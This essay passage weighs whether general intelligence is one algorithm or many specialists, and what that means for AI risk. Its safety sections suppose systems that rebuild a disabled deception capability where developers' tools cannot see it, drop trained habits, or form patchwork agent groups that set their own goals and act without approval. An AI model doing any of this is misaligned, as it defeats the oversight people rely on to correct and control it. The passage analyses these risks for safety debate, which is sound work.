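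Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on 23 November. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual input from people. They themselves checked the argument and then simplified it. The practical benefit is small because the old factor was already tiny, but Aaronson calls the question "a huge open problem" and says his wife, also a complexity theorist, spent roughly two years on it.

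### Goldfeder and colleagues or their critics?

The spanning tree algorithm does only one job, but does it far faster and more reliably than Astra would by reasoning about each network in text. It illustrates the advantage of specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues describe. It also fits their definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is about acquiring new skills rather than having them all from the start.

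Astra's discovery of a linear-time spanning tree algorithm is harder to reconcile with their recommendation to build "the strongest available specialists" for scientific discovery and combine them where necessary. It is hard to see what specialist a developer could have trained to find the algorithm, since there were no earlier examples to learn from and nobody needs the specialist once the first has been found. Astra must have drawn on what it learned from other problems. For work that has to be done only once, positive transfer within a general system may be the only source of help.

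Astra plays unfamiliar games and writes software, so a critic who called it a specialist in reasoning would be using "specialist" very broadly, even though it had presumably practised a lot of mathematics and programming. A fairer objection is that nobody has compared Astra with a model of the same size trained only on mathematics. Such a model might have found the algorithm sooner.

Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that a system that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it becomes specialised internally, for example by sending different tasks to different parts. With that exception, any generalist that matched the specialist could be counted as a collection of specialists. The prediction is testable only if someone states in advance how separate the parts must be. The arithmetic routines and expert subnetworks that researchers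 have found inside language models are not separate in any simple way.

The advice to specialise is sound for tasks like protein folding, which have their own kind of data, little overlap with ordinary text and an enormous number of uses. It is much weaker for finance, medicine or contest mathematics, where a model tuned for one subject may soon be outperformed by the next general model. For problems that nobody has solved before, recent evidence favours building a general system and using it to write the specialised one.

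## What does the answer change for the risks of advanced AI?

A general system that can write its own specialized algorithms, as Astra did for spanning trees, could do a lot of harm if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. People who study this risk disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive suddenly and whether building only narrow systems would be safer. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what generality is.

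### If general intelligence is a single algorithm

Thane Ruthenis thinks that general intelligence requires Turing-completeness, and that a system either has the general planning algorithm or lacks it. In the 2023 essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis infers that capability will jump when a system acquires the algorithm, and that safety methods developed on earlier systems will then fail.

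Ruthenis uses language models to illustrate what a system without the algorithm can do. If you tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made routine for arithmetic, with a blank for the variable's name. More abstract routines, such as "solve an equation", have more blanks. On this account, a language model can adapt only by using routines that gradient descent gave it, whereas a general intelligence could make new ones itself.

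This difference would matter for safety. Suppose developers find and disable the part of a network that is active when it deceives people. A system with a fixed set of routines would lose the ability, but one that can create routines might build a replacement that the developers' tools don't recognise. Ruthenis expects good habits from training to be as fragile as that fix, because a general planner can reconsider them, much as a person can overcome a phobia through therapy.

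The general algorithm might be weak when it first appears. Modern humans, after all, spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built cities. Ruthenis thinks developers who experimented on the system at this stage would probably learn the wrong lessons, because the older routines would still determine most of what it did, and methods that controlled those routines would look successful. By the time the general algorithm clearly mattered, the system might be smarter than its developers. The weak stage could also be very short, because today's training runs may use far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs.

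Ruthenis compares the jump to the sudden improvement seen in networks like the one that learned modular addition. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because that network's rotation method developed gradually before its test results improved, and someone examining its internals could have predicted the improvement. Ruthenis agrees that good enough tools could give a warning, but wrote that we didn't yet have them.

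### Does generality come in degrees?

The commenter cfoster0 objected that if there is a threshold, it may be very low and we may already have passed it. Very simple machines are Turing-general, and planning algorithms have existed for decades. On this view, people outdid other animals because language let them accumulate knowledge, which made a huge difference but happened gradually over many generations.

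Ruthenis replied that people can work out what any animal is doing and why it succeeds, whereas if each species had only its own specialised abilities, we would sometimes see octopuses succeed in ways we could never understand. Ruthenis also argued that language and culture would be useless without a planner that can handle entirely new ideas, so they can't replace the general algorithm as an explanation. In Ruthenis's view, the small networks of the 1990s didn't learn the algorithm because it helps only a system that already has a detailed model of the world.

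The octopus argument seems weak to me. As cfoster0 pointed out, animals and the rest of nature baffled people at first, and people came to understand them by accumulating concepts and instruments over a long time. We would expect this if understanding comes in degrees.

But a property that comes in degrees can still produce a sudden change. Another commenter compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series. One way to read the comparison is that each improvement a system makes to itself allows a further one that is $r$ times as large. If the first improvement has size $a$, the total is

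$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

| $r$ | Total improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2a$ |
| 0.8 | $5a$ |
| 0.9 | $10a$ |
| 0.99 | $100a$ |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A steady rise in $r$ has little effect for a long time and then an enormous one. People can therefore worry about a sudden jump without believing that generality is all or nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people most alarmed about AI, yet the companion page to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that generality "admits of degrees".

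Events since 2023 challenge Ruthenis's claim that an AI system either isn't an AGI, and so won't produce new research results, or is one, and so threatens humanity's survival. Astra's algorithm was a new result, and no catastrophe followed. Either useful research doesn't require the general algorithm, or Astra has it and people have survived so far. Ruthenis could answer that Astra only combined familiar ideas, or that its general part is still weak. Ruthenis does warn in the essay that a weak general intelligence would be very hard to tell apart from an advanced set of routines. But if that is true, it is hard to see what test results could count against the theory.

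Sudden jumps in test scores aren't good evidence for it either. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply during 2026, but the test's squared scoring exaggerates the change, since a system that halves its number of actions can quadruple its score on a level.

### If it is a collection of specialists

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod infers from the ensemble hypothesis that superhuman ability would arrive slowly, because a system would have to learn each domain separately. The essay also argues that better predictions within a domain usually bring diminishing economic returns. An insurer that already estimates its risks to within 1% has little to gain from getting to within 0.1%. If the improvement doesn't help anywhere else, developers may stop paying for it long before the system is strongly superhuman. DragonGod admits there are exceptions, such as markets where the best forecaster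 takes nearly all the profit and even a tiny lead can be very valuable.

A commenter asked why an AI couldn't learn all the domains in parallel, and I think this is a serious problem for the forecast. A person who needs five years to master a field can master perhaps eight in a career, but a company with enough hardware and data could train specialists in a thousand fields at once and copy them as often as it liked. So if the ensemble hypothesis is right, superhuman ability would be more expensive to develop but wouldn't necessarily take long.

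The answer suggests that ability will be uneven. Developers would have to test for each dangerous skill separately, because a system's results in law would be weak evidence of its ability to break into computers. Uneven progress isn't obviously safer, since a system could become dangerous in one field while people still dismissed it for its mistakes in another.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

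An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs an even better one, and so on until AI far surpasses people. François Chollet, who proposed ARC-AGI, argued in a 2017 essay that such an explosion is impossible because all intelligence is specialised. He had already predicted in *The Singularity is not coming* that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate.

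He began with the no free lunch theorem, which he took to show that general intelligence doesn't exist. Human intelligence, he wrote, is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. If intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and upbringing, then improving the brain alone won't achieve much, in the same way that speeding up a conveyor belt won't speed up a whole factory.

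Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His main argument was that some methods are more general than others in our world, even if none succeeds in every possible world.

His example is predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. The narrowest method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for one particular coin. A more general method, Laplace's rule, uses the flips so far. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

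$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 73 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives a 72.5% chance of heads, almost as good as knowing the answer in advance. After 7 heads in 100 flips, it gives 7.8%, while the narrow method still gives 73%. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, but a person notices the pattern and predicts each flip correctly. Solomonoff's method would learn any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

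Chollet's argument depends on inferring that a mind specialised for our world is limited in what it can do in our world, which doesn't follow. A mind that expects the future to resemble the past is specialised, because it would be helpless in a universe without regularities, but this doesn't limit it in ours. People have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the same physics holds there. Yudkowsky expects that people could also learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes, without a brain that can move eight arms directly.

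He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This shows that human ability isn't an upper limit, but it is weaker evidence about science. A Go program can play millions of games, each scored as soon as it ends, whereas a clinical trial can take years.

Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is better, and it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is general. When one part of a process improves itself, the other parts start to hold it back. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but whose computers don't speed up to match, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. That is possible only if the researchers originally spent no more than about 2% of their time waiting for things that don't speed up. If they spent 20%, progress would be at most five times as fast. Yudkowsky expects the researchers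 to avoid some of the waiting by choosing smaller experiments.

Whether AI improvements lead to further improvements quickly enough to cause an explosion is therefore an empirical question. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases where progress explodes, only speeds up by some multiple, or fizzles out. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule freed computing power that could go into better AI, but a gain of less than 1% would fizzle out by itself.

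### Armstrong's doubt about generalists

In the 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether people who worried about AI were overestimating general systems. He pointed out that AI had made great progress on narrow tasks and very little on general intelligence. He suggested that a generalist's performance might always be "pitifully inadequate" compared with a specialist's.

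He gave a simple model in which a system has social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose the first three systems in the table are equally hard to build.

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
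| Social and spatial specialists, badly joined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| The same two, perfectly joined | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

Although multiplying the scores favours balanced systems, the social specialist still beats the generalist. Armstrong concluded that the most dangerous AI might have the bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one field. A commenter added that any narrow tool becomes such a system when a person uses it, because the person supplies the general intelligence.

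Armstrong himself gave the main counterexample, that someone could make a good generalist by networking specialists together. He usually pictured dangerous AI this way too. The last two rows (I added the second) show how much the pair's power depends on the connection. The pair is weaker than the social specialist alone if the connection works badly, and 20 times as powerful if it works perfectly. Armstrong thought the connection might be difficult, given how awkwardly people and computers work together.

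He also mentioned that a system might be very good at writing specialised programs. Astra and AlphaEvolve have since done this, and general models have overtaken several specialists, so his doubt is much less convincing than it was in 2014.

### Can developers change a system's goals?

A dangerous system would be less of a problem if its developers could simply give it different goals. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people often confuse this claim about what is possible with a claim about what is likely. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge instead discusses whether a system can switch goals while it is running.

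A route planner has a map, a procedure for searching the map, and a rule for scoring routes. If the driver wants to avoid tolls instead of saving time, only the scoring rule has to change. Millidge calls this design fully factored because the model of the world, the planner and the goal are separate parts.

Planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, however, so engineers often train a network to choose actions directly. Most of the computation for planning then happens once, during training, and afterwards the network acts out of habit, as Alice does when she drives to work. But it may not learn anything that didn't matter for its original goal. If Alice's office moves, her memorised route is useless, and she may never have noticed the streets she now needs. Similarly, a network that performs very well under one reward may perform badly under another. Millidge regards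 this as another case of the trade-off between generality and efficiency, and expects practical systems to fall somewhere between the two.

Developers can't correct a mixed system by replacing one component, and retraining may leave some of the old habits in place. But the mix also has a safety benefit, because the system would have trouble pursuing a new goal of its own competently when many of its skills are tied to the old one.

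Today's language models can switch goals more easily than Millidge's example suggests. A model can write a speech for the prosecution and then one for the defence without retraining. One commenter argued that such models can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training text contains people pursuing all of them. More capable systems might be more flexible still. *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* includes a guess that a superintelligence would end up with a cleanly factored mind. Ruthenis, whose theory includes a planning algorithm that accepts any objective, would presumably agree. But if capable systems remain collections of habits and routines, Millidge's mixture is more likely to last.

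### Building narrow systems on purpose

*Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* proposes a "subtraction test". Suppose separate narrow models could provide everything people want from AGI, such as better medicines and faster research. Would we lose anything by not having a general model? If not, there is a good case for building the narrow models, since a very capable general system with the wrong goals could leave us worse off than several narrow systems with the right ones.

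The essay distinguishes having many skills from being able to extend them. One system might have a thousand skills that never transfer to anything new, while another has only a hundred but can use each to learn something slightly unfamiliar, then use that to learn something even less familiar. I think this is the most useful distinction for safety, because developers can test a thousand fixed skills one by one but can't list in advance everything the second system might learn.

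Ruthenis doubts that useful narrow systems are possible, because a system that can handle the unfamiliar abstractions needed to invent a new field of mathematics also has the machinery to invent deception. But such a system may still lack a reason to deceive, or enough knowledge of people to do it well. Many useful tasks also don't require new abstractions. AlphaFold has been very valuable to biologists, though it has no information about people.

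A more practical objection is that developers may build general systems anyway. A company that builds only narrow models could lose customers to a competitor whose general model does all their tasks. This pressure is strongest where tasks are varied or new. Training may also produce generality that nobody aimed for, as when language models learned to translate and write programs by predicting text. The essay rightly replies that neither point shows that building general systems is wise. But a policy of building only narrow systems would still have to address both competition and unplanned generality, for example through an agreement between competitors and limits on how broadly they train their models.

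### Are specialists with a coordinator any safer?

Even if every model stayed narrow, people could connect them. K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities would more likely come from many coordinated AI services with limited tasks than from a single agent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would count as a general intelligence, since much of human achievement also depends on narrow expertise.

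*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a *patchwork AGI*. In its example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage arrangements like this, because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks.

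A patchwork could make possible again the jump in capability that the ensemble hypothesis seemed to rule out. If the specialists already exist, a better coordinator could suddenly make them far more capable, as in Armstrong's table. This might also go unnoticed, because developers usually test one model at a time, and each could pass its own tests while the group could do things nobody had tested. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

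The danger depends heavily on what the coordinator does. If it only sends each request to the right specialist, and people decide what to ask for and what to do with the answer, the collection is more like a set of tools. If the coordinator chooses its own intermediate goals, remembers what worked and acts without approval, the collection poses much the same risks as a single general agent. Yudkowsky made this point in his reply to Chollet, writing that it matters little whether we picture "a hundred agents or a single agency" if the whole behaves coherently. A group may not need a central coordinator, because agents could hire one another in a market. Genewein and colleagues note that, like a corporation, a group of AI agents might develop goals that differ from those of its members.

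A patchwork has one safety advantage over a single network. Its parts have to send each other messages, which people can read, restrict or block if the agents write them in a form people understand. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping groups of agents in a closed environment, where a person checks payments and other outside actions before they take effect. But responsibility is harder to assign than with a single agent. If agents from a dozen companies together cause harm, each company may be able to show that its own agent did nothing unusual.
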